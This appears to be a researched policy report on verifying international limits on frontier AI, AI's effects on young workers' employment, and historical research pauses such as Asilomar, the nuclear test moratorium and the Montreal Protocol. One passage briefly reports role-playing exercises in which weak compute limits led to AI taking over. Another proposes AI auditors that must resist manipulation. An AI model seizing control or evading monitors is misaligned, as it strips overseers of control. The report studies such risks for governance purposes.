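Some checks need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any left. Kokotajlo suggests that inspectors could simply touch the chips to make sure they are cold. This would work today, but the chips would have to be off, so they could not serve customers.

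Estimates differ on how long the better technology would take. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could have the new system working in six to 18 months, and Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, suggests a few years if governments make a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a neutral data centre that both sides trusted to analyse the results without revealing secrets. The longer estimate seems safer to plan around, because the devices would have to withstand attack by a government and hardly anyone has tested them against such an attack.

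### Checking limits on research

Better methods could make limits on training irrelevant, so Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how inspectors could enforce those restrictions. It reports an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips. A cluster of eight H100s is half the size of the smallest one that would have to be declared under the draft treaty, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

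Small experiments are not enough, though, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Researchers have to test them on more chips, which are easier to detect. Scher suggests that inspectors at large data centres also look for methods that nobody has published or declared. A secret laboratory that discovered a better method would want to train a large model with it, and most large data centres would be under inspection. This would not stop a laboratory that also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem.

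The paper lists 28 possible measures. Scher puts the most weight on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for finding secret projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers the way the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

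At declared companies, AI systems could read all the code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see everything. These systems would have to resist manipulation, and inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code.

Countries could quickly start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work to check on each other, but most checks on how chips are used need more research. Legal powers to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

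Automating AI research makes secret projects harder to find. Until now, such a project would have needed some of the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to advance frontier AI, and any of them might reveal it. Once AI can do the research, the project mainly needs chips and a copy of a capable model. AI already does a growing share of the research, so whistleblowers will probably become less useful the longer governments wait. One advantage of automation is that people object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of scientists.

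Scher also expects a legal ban to deter most people even without inspections. He guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. The guess has little bearing on a secret government project, whose staff would not fear prosecution at home. He is unsure how easy limits on research would be to check, and warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression.

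### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Plan A depends on secret projects being too small to matter. A passage from its supplement, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. That many actual H100s would draw about a gigawatt of power, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The group's example of a secret site is under a hydroelectric power station.

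Linking ordinary computers would be a poor substitute. Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the largest successful training run spread over many places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model this way would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers.

Kokotajlo's rule implies that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would do research about an eighth as fast as a project with all of it. If the secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do so in about three months. Kokotajlo therefore argues that anyone who fears a quick secret breakthrough should fear the present race even more. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that one would last.

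Better algorithms are the bigger threat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. If that pace continues, in a little under four years a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute could do what required all of it at the start.

Plan A would also slow work on algorithms, but one critic who debated the plan with the AI Futures Project doubted that regulators could slow it by more than half. The critic imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its AI slightly smarter. An American agency with 200 staff, busy with other complaints, takes months to react, and by then companies elsewhere have copied the method.

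If the critic is right, the hidden chips would need nearly eight years instead of four. A project that began in 2029 would then reach that point around 2037, in the middle of the planned pause. This calculation probably overstates the project's speed, because it assumes that the project learns of every improvement and can use it on a small scale.

The group replies that the open projects would have far more chips and could speed up if they had to stay ahead. That is less reassuring between 2035 and 2040, when the projects are supposed to have stopped, although their owners would still have vast numbers of expert-level AIs to help with defence. Alexander accepts that no agreement could work once university computers were able to train a dangerous model, which is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. Improving algorithms would limit how long this agreement could last, just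 as accumulating chips limit Gan's.

The same critic would rather destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, which might take 10 to 20 years to replace. Officials can find a factory much more easily than they can judge an algorithm. The group thought this approach might be at least as good as Plan A. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful in a world where nobody else had advanced AI.

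### Inspection and secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Often no arrangement meets both conditions, so states keep arming even when each would gain from an agreement.

This is a serious problem for AI because the details that prove compliance are often the ones a rival most wants. If Chinese inspectors read an American company's training code to check for forbidden methods, they would also learn the permitted ones. A monitoring device inside a data centre could also be used for spying.

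Plan A proposes ending most secrecy at the research sites. Anyone in the world could see nearly everything that a company's own researchers see, and could run the same experiments, though the models' weights would stay protected. A METR employee, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks this would make compliance almost trivial to check. Rival companies could study one another's work and complain immediately, and outside scientists could find dangers that no regulator had thought to ask about. At present, METR has to explain why each detail it wants to publish bears on risk.

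The same writer says that total transparency would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead. Kokotajlo thinks the loss would be smaller than it looks because he assumes Chinese intelligence already gets most American methods. He may be right, but a president would find it hard to justify publishing the secrets to voters on that assumption.

Publishing everything could also spread dangerous knowledge. In the discussion with the AI Futures Project, another critic warned that people might use newly published methods to improve models whose weights anyone can already download. Inspectors could not take those models back. The group expected openness to discourage companies from looking for better algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once. But one member later accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

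A less drastic solution is an inspection that gives only a yes or no answer. Kokotajlo describes Chinese auditors bringing a device that runs Chinese AI systems to an American data centre. The systems would examine everything and report whether the company had broken a rule, and the auditors would then destroy the device. American auditors would do the same in China. Nobody has built such a device yet. The inspections would also need much more precise rules than full openness does, because the device could look only for violations defined in advance.

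Checking limits on compute exposes fewer company secrets than checking limits on research. Inspectors can count chips, read a power meter and confirm that the connections between chips are slow without learning how a company trains its models. An agreement could therefore begin with compute. But limits that ignore what the compute is used for have their own dangers. In a few of the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises, governments cut compute for AI development without looking at how companies used it. Safety research made little progress, a new administration removed the limits, and AI took over. Because these exercises are games, they illustrate the risk but don't show how likely it is.

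### What governments have agreed so far

No agreement of this kind is close. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding if one country's AI attacked the other's computers. The channel resembles the early steps in Scher and colleagues' draft, but it doesn't let either country inspect the other's data centres.

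Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Even if both leaders meant it, each would have trouble checking that the other was complying, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved what a machine had recommended.

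The two countries that matter most did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and neither did Google or Meta. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

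Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request is not binding. A year would be enough to set up inspectors' visits and whistleblower programmes, but by most of the estimates above, the devices that check what chips are doing would take longer to finish.

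The United States could start on those devices without China. Kokotajlo now thinks his group should have had the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since an offer to slow down would be more believable from a government that had already begun. The US government could also tell companies that it may later require monitoring equipment in new data centres, which would give them a reason to develop it. If the equipment does not exist when the two countries reach a deal, they will have to switch off many of their chips or take each other's word until engineers have built it.

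## How much work is AI displacing, and can policy redirect it?

AI has so far had little visible effect on total employment in the United States. The clearest change is among people starting their careers, who are finding fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI. A tax on automation would do little for young workers if something else is keeping them out of these jobs.

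### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of the extent to which language models could do or speed up an occupation's tasks.

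Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

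Some of the 19% gap could reflect young people taking other jobs, so it does not mean that AI has put 19% of them out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten who would have entered exposed occupations take other jobs instead, the groups have 90 and 110 workers, an 18% gap, although everyone is employed. In the ADP sample, total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change for young workers barely affects employment in the sample as a whole.

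Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, also found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, while fewer contracts have ended. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

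How people use AI seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the AI from those where they mostly work with it. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use. For those aged 41 to 49, it was 2.4 points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use. One possible reason is that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience. This is the best evidence so far that labour-replacing and labour-complementing AI affect employment differently, though it relies on one company's users and on Claude's classification of their conversations.

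Pay has changed much less than employment, with base salaries following similar paths in more and less exposed occupations. However, the payroll data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where exposure is high. Employers may also be slow to adjust salaries.

### Why studies disagree

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

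The two studies measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a restaurant counts as employed in the household survey, but the payroll study would show one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation. Household surveys also have small samples, so they can miss moderate changes in one age group. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence that graduates are getting the jobs they trained for.

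The payroll sample may also exaggerate the change because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. At the ADP firms, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed group from 2022 to 2024. In the Census Bureau's broader American Community Survey, the difference was 2.2 points and could have been zero. If start-ups and small firms are hiring some of the young people whom large firms no longer recruit, the payroll study would miss those hires.

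The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation of the payroll results flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who credit them with suggesting interest rates as an alternative explanation, tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that differed in AI exposure but were otherwise similar. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group.

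| Other differences taken into account | Gap by June 2026, percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, and the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work in 2022.

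Controlling for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35% graduates, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing graduates with everyone else. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would have made employers less willing to hire them even without AI. But AI is especially good at the kind of work people learn at university, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

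Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as payroll data allowed and still found a link to AI. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work. One plausible reason remote work would matter is that beginners are harder to train at a distance, so firms that let staff work from home may prefer experienced people.

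The measured fall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations depends on the starting date. These occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, because office staff could work from home while shops and restaurants closed. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed group had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed group, and it has since fallen by about 30. A study that starts at the peak would show the full 30-point fall, although about 13 of those points only reversed the earlier rise. November 2022 is a fairer starting point, because the gap had by then returned to about its pre-pandemic level. The 17 or 18 points lost since are harder to explain as a return to normal.

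The published figures also come from different methods, so the rise from 13% to 19% is not a single series. The original August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13% decline, and a later version reported 16%. Those estimates adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, while the current 19% simply compares groups of occupations. The increase from 15% to 19% is the better guide to the trend.

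It is fairly clear that young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI at large American firms. AI has probably caused part of the problem, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured how much. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't in 41 countries. They separate the effect of higher productivity, which can lead a firm to hire more people of every kind, from changes in the tasks left for each kind of worker. This comparison may not isolate AI's effect, since a firm may adopt AI because it is already growing, and other firms may stop hiring because they expect to adopt it soon.

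### Labour's share of income and productivity

Employee pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

Many economists would expect the labour share to fall if machines replaced people, but it can also fall for other reasons. Labour's share is roughly pay per hour divided by output per hour, so it falls whenever pay grows more slowly than productivity. If output per hour rises by 2.1% and hourly pay by 1.1% after inflation, a share of 50% drops to about 49.5%. Weak unions, a few very profitable companies or higher rents could each cause this without any automation.

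Workers' share of a firm's income can also fall while the firm is hiring. Park and Shin (2025) found in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity* that South Korean firms adopting AI increased both employment and output per worker, while labour's share of their income fell. A government that watched only labour's share might conclude that these firms were cutting jobs.

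Productivity growth is just as hard to interpret. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale while output kept growing, output per hour should rise unusually fast, and 2.1% is not unusually fast. But weak growth elsewhere in the economy could hide gains from AI, and firms often spend time and money reorganising before a new technology makes them more productive. Faster growth would not be strong evidence of displacement either, since productivity can also rise when a recession closes the least efficient firms.

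### Why large gains on tasks can produce little extra output

Software development shows how AI can transform a task while having much less effect on an industry's output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output with autocomplete, with agents that work alongside them and with agents that work alone, as a multiple of what they would have produced without these tools.

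| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. People still had to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare each release. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or customers need more time to find the good ones.

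Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple example shows what that implies. Suppose a stage depends equally on the code it receives and on human review. If the amount of review stays the same and the amount of code is multiplied by *x*, output is multiplied by

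(½*x*<sup>−3</sup> + ½)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by no more than 26%. The real gains are larger at some stages because agents now help with more than writing code.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an earlier period. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions (short blocks of code) in the United States but raised developers' code output by only 3.6%. Experienced developers seem to have benefited. If AI writes the code and experienced staff check it, a company still needs people but has less work for beginners, which would fit the payroll results for young workers.

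These estimates leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The estimates also reflect a code-review bottleneck that could disappear. If agents learn to review code as reliably as experienced developers do, releases could rise sharply and those developers would lose the advantage that now protects them. The modest effects on output today are therefore a poor guide to how many jobs will be affected later.

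### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

Governments can redirect AI only if companies respond to prices and rules by changing what they invent or buy. The car industry provides good evidence that prices can affect invention. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars with patents for combustion engines in 80 countries. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and carmakers depend on different markets, so some faced larger increases in fuel prices than others.

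A 10% higher fuel price led to about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer for combustion engines. A company that would have produced 100 of each would instead produce 110 and 94, raising the clean share from 50% to 54%. Aghion and colleagues also found that companies tend to keep inventing in the field they already know. A company with many engine patents is likely to produce more, so changing direction becomes harder the longer a government waits.

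For AI, the closest equivalent would be a change in the cost of employing people relative to the cost of software. Cheaper labour would give employers a reason to buy tools that help their staff, and developers a reason to build them. But nobody can separate general-purpose AI models that help workers from those that replace them as clearly as a patent examiner can tell a battery from a petrol engine. A change in prices would therefore probably affect the products built with a model more than the model itself.

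### South Korea's smaller tax credit for robots

South Korea provides a more direct test of whether taxes affect automation. For years it let companies subtract part of the cost of automated equipment from their tax bills. In 2018, a new government cut this credit from 5% to 3% for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small firms kept 7%. Newspapers called the cut a robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy.

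*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) includes a study of the change, written with four colleagues. It found that South Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than they would have if they had followed the trend in Japanese industries. The drop was larger in industries where more firms lost part of the credit.

The 30% drop in robot purchases is suspiciously large, since the tax credit cut added only about $2,000 to the cost of a $100,000 robot. The same government raised other taxes on large companies and their owners, so firms may have been responding to the whole programme or to what they expected next. Comparing firms within South Korea accounts for events that affected the whole country, but it doesn't fully separate the credit cut from the other tax changes, because most of those also fell on larger firms. The result is good evidence that tax credits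 influence robot purchases, but the 30% figure is a poor guide to what another country should expect.

The effect on jobs was much smaller. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported in its summary that affected firms increased employment. In Braun's full results, the average increase is 2% and could be due to chance. Firms that could easily raise money employed about 4% more people, but their wage bills did not rise significantly, which suggests that the new staff were relatively low-paid. Firms short of money cut investment without hiring anyone. Braun also cites a study by Kang and colleagues, who found that employment rose by 3.8% at firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell.

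South Korea therefore seems to have gained some jobs, but not better-paid ones. The better-financed firms also increased their sales and profits after the cut, so the old credit may have encouraged them to buy robots they did not need. This result is a better argument for ending a subsidy than for introducing a tax. It may also be specific to South Korea, which has more robots per factory worker than any other country and so had more opportunity to overinvest.

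These results apply only partly to AI. A robot is an expensive machine that a tax office can list, while a company can buy AI as a monthly subscription or as a feature of software it already uses. A tax may also be too small to change an employer's decision. In the earlier example of $500 software that replaces a $50,000 worker, even a 100% tax would leave the employer $49,000 better off. A tax would affect the decision mainly where software and people cost about the same.

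### What worker representation does to automation

In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini compared more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots than otherwise similar ones without them. This is a correlation, and successful firms may be more likely to have both. But representatives could also make automation easier by negotiating training and reassuring staff that they will share the benefits.

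A German reform provides a better test of cause and effect. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while many founded later did not. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Worker directors had no effect on wages or on labour's share of income, and if anything, companies that had them invested more in buildings and equipment.

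Worker representation therefore looks like a weak way to slow automation or raise pay. It may still change how a company uses its machines, which robot counts and wage bills would not show and which is especially important for general-purpose AI. But the shareholders' side could always outvote German worker directors with a third of the votes. These studies also mostly concern older technology, so nobody yet knows what a works council with real power over the use of AI would do.

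### Acting now or waiting

The case for waiting is that governments could easily tax the wrong thing. Total employment is still growing, graduate unemployment has not jumped, and AI may explain only part of young workers' problems. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026) modelled the American economy and found that the best long-run tax on robots is zero, even when automation displaces unskilled workers, because the lost investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) proposes rewarding firms that adopt AI while keeping or adding staff.

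The case for acting now is that the evidence will always arrive late. The gap for young workers grew by four points in less than a year, and firms that train fewer beginners today will have fewer experienced people to check AI's work in ten years. Aghion's results suggest that companies will also become harder to redirect as they build up knowledge of labour-replacing products. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, thinks AI could be more disruptive than factory automation was, and notes that the United States made little effort to help workers then.

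The evidence is strong enough to justify only some measures. Ending tax advantages for automation makes sense whether or not AI is the main cause of workers' current problems, because a government has no good reason to subsidize replacing people with machines that are no more productive. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument implies that the United States has more reason than Denmark to try steering automation, because its safety net is weaker. A heavy new tax on AI would need better evidence of displacement and a way to avoid taxing tools that help workers.

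Under several proposals, measures would take effect automatically in response to an economic indicator. Anthropic's framework and Casar's bill both use the unemployment rate, but that rate would miss much of what appears in the payroll data. It doesn't count young people who settle for worse jobs or stay at university because firms aren't hiring. A better indicator would be the rate at which firms hire people in their early twenties into occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already publish regular indicators from ADP's records, and a government could collect the same information from all employers through the payroll tax system.

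## What happened when research was paused before?

A rule that slows or redirects a technology has to last even after people start losing money or position because of it. Scientists and governments have previously held back from things they could have done, with results ranging from near-total success to a surge in the forbidden activity. AI companies have also paused parts of their own work, but never for long.

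### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would copy DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

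The letter had no legal force, but nobody is known to have breached the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. Risky work would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

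The scientists who stopped were few, knew one another, mostly depended on public grants and had no product to sell yet. Compliance became harder once they had one. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet cleared.

### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, often to learn which natural changes would make it more dangerous. In 2011 two laboratories reported making bird flu viruses that could pass between ferrets through the air. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. On 17 October that year the government stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more easily spread among mammals. It asked researchers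 who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

The pause lasted just over three years. It halted 21 projects by NIH's later count, but the agency then exempted 10 of them. Officials used the time to commission a risk analysis of more than 1,000 pages and write a new review procedure. Funding resumed in December 2017, once the procedure was ready. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end similarly, once a regulator had its rules in place.

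The government could enforce the pause because it controlled the money. For the same reason, the pause did not bind laboratories funded privately or by other governments. People still dispute NIH's 2016 decision that the definition of paused research did not cover a grant supporting work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The three years of review did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

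### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, with no treaty or inspections in place. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off. The preparations must have begun well before the announcement. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the announcement.

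The talks on banning all nuclear tests failed largely over inspection. Distant instruments could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed within two weeks to ban all the others. The Partial Test Ban Treaty covers the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each country could detect a test from outside the other's territory.

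The three original members of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty have kept to it, apart from some underground tests that leaked radioactivity across borders. France and China never signed and went on testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

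Something similar could happen with AI if a limit on pretraining pushed companies towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warned.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. They soon tightened it to require rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, and they created a fund to help the poorer countries pay for the change.

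Every UN member has since joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. Members could not trade CFCs with outsiders, so countries that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Substitutes mattered even more. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had shelved its research on substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more and nobody had to buy them. It resumed the work once limits looked likely, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

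There was some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Air samples revealed the breach without anyone entering a factory, although detection took years.

### How AI compares

The nuclear case has two rows in the table because the informal moratorium and the treaty ended so differently.

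| Case | Who had to hold back | Commercial stakes | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small academic field | Low at the time | Hard, though colleagues talked | Other experiments | Held for seven months, then gave way to rules |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | 21 projects with US funding | Low | Easy for the funder, with no check on others | Safer virus research | Held for three years, with 10 exemptions |
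| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Three governments | Low, but very high military stakes | Easy for large tests, hard for small underground ones | None for full-scale tests | Collapsed after 34 months |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Three nuclear powers at first | Low, but very high military stakes | Easy | Underground tests | Held among members, while testing moved underground |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Few producers, but eventually every country | Moderate | Fairly easy for total emissions, slow for the source | Available within a few years | Nearly complete phase-out |
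| Frontier AI | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries | Very high | Easy for large data centres, hard for what the chips are doing | Existing models for many uses, nothing for a strategic lead | Only short, partial stops so far |

The small number of frontier developers is the main advantage for a pause in AI, but that advantage will shrink as the compute needed for a given model falls. The commercial stakes are far higher than in any of the earlier cases. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but Anthropic and OpenAI have little to sell apart from their models. Quartz reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and its investors expect a return.

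The other weak point is that some users have no substitute for newer AI models. A hospital can manage with the models it already has, much as a refrigerator can run on a different gas, but a government that wants a military advantage over a rival has no such alternative. In that respect, AI is closest to the test moratorium, the only case in the table that broke down.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark is more hopeful about nuclear history, pointing out that bitter rivals still managed to limit their weapons. But the company also warned, in a passage Goldstein quotes, that the inspections behind agreements such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took decades to build. The 1963 treaty shows a quicker way, because negotiators chose a limit they could check with existing instruments. For AI, this approach would favour starting with very large data centres and accepting that some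 research would continue elsewhere.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

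On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, stronger models were available.
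- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the race objection to companies. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

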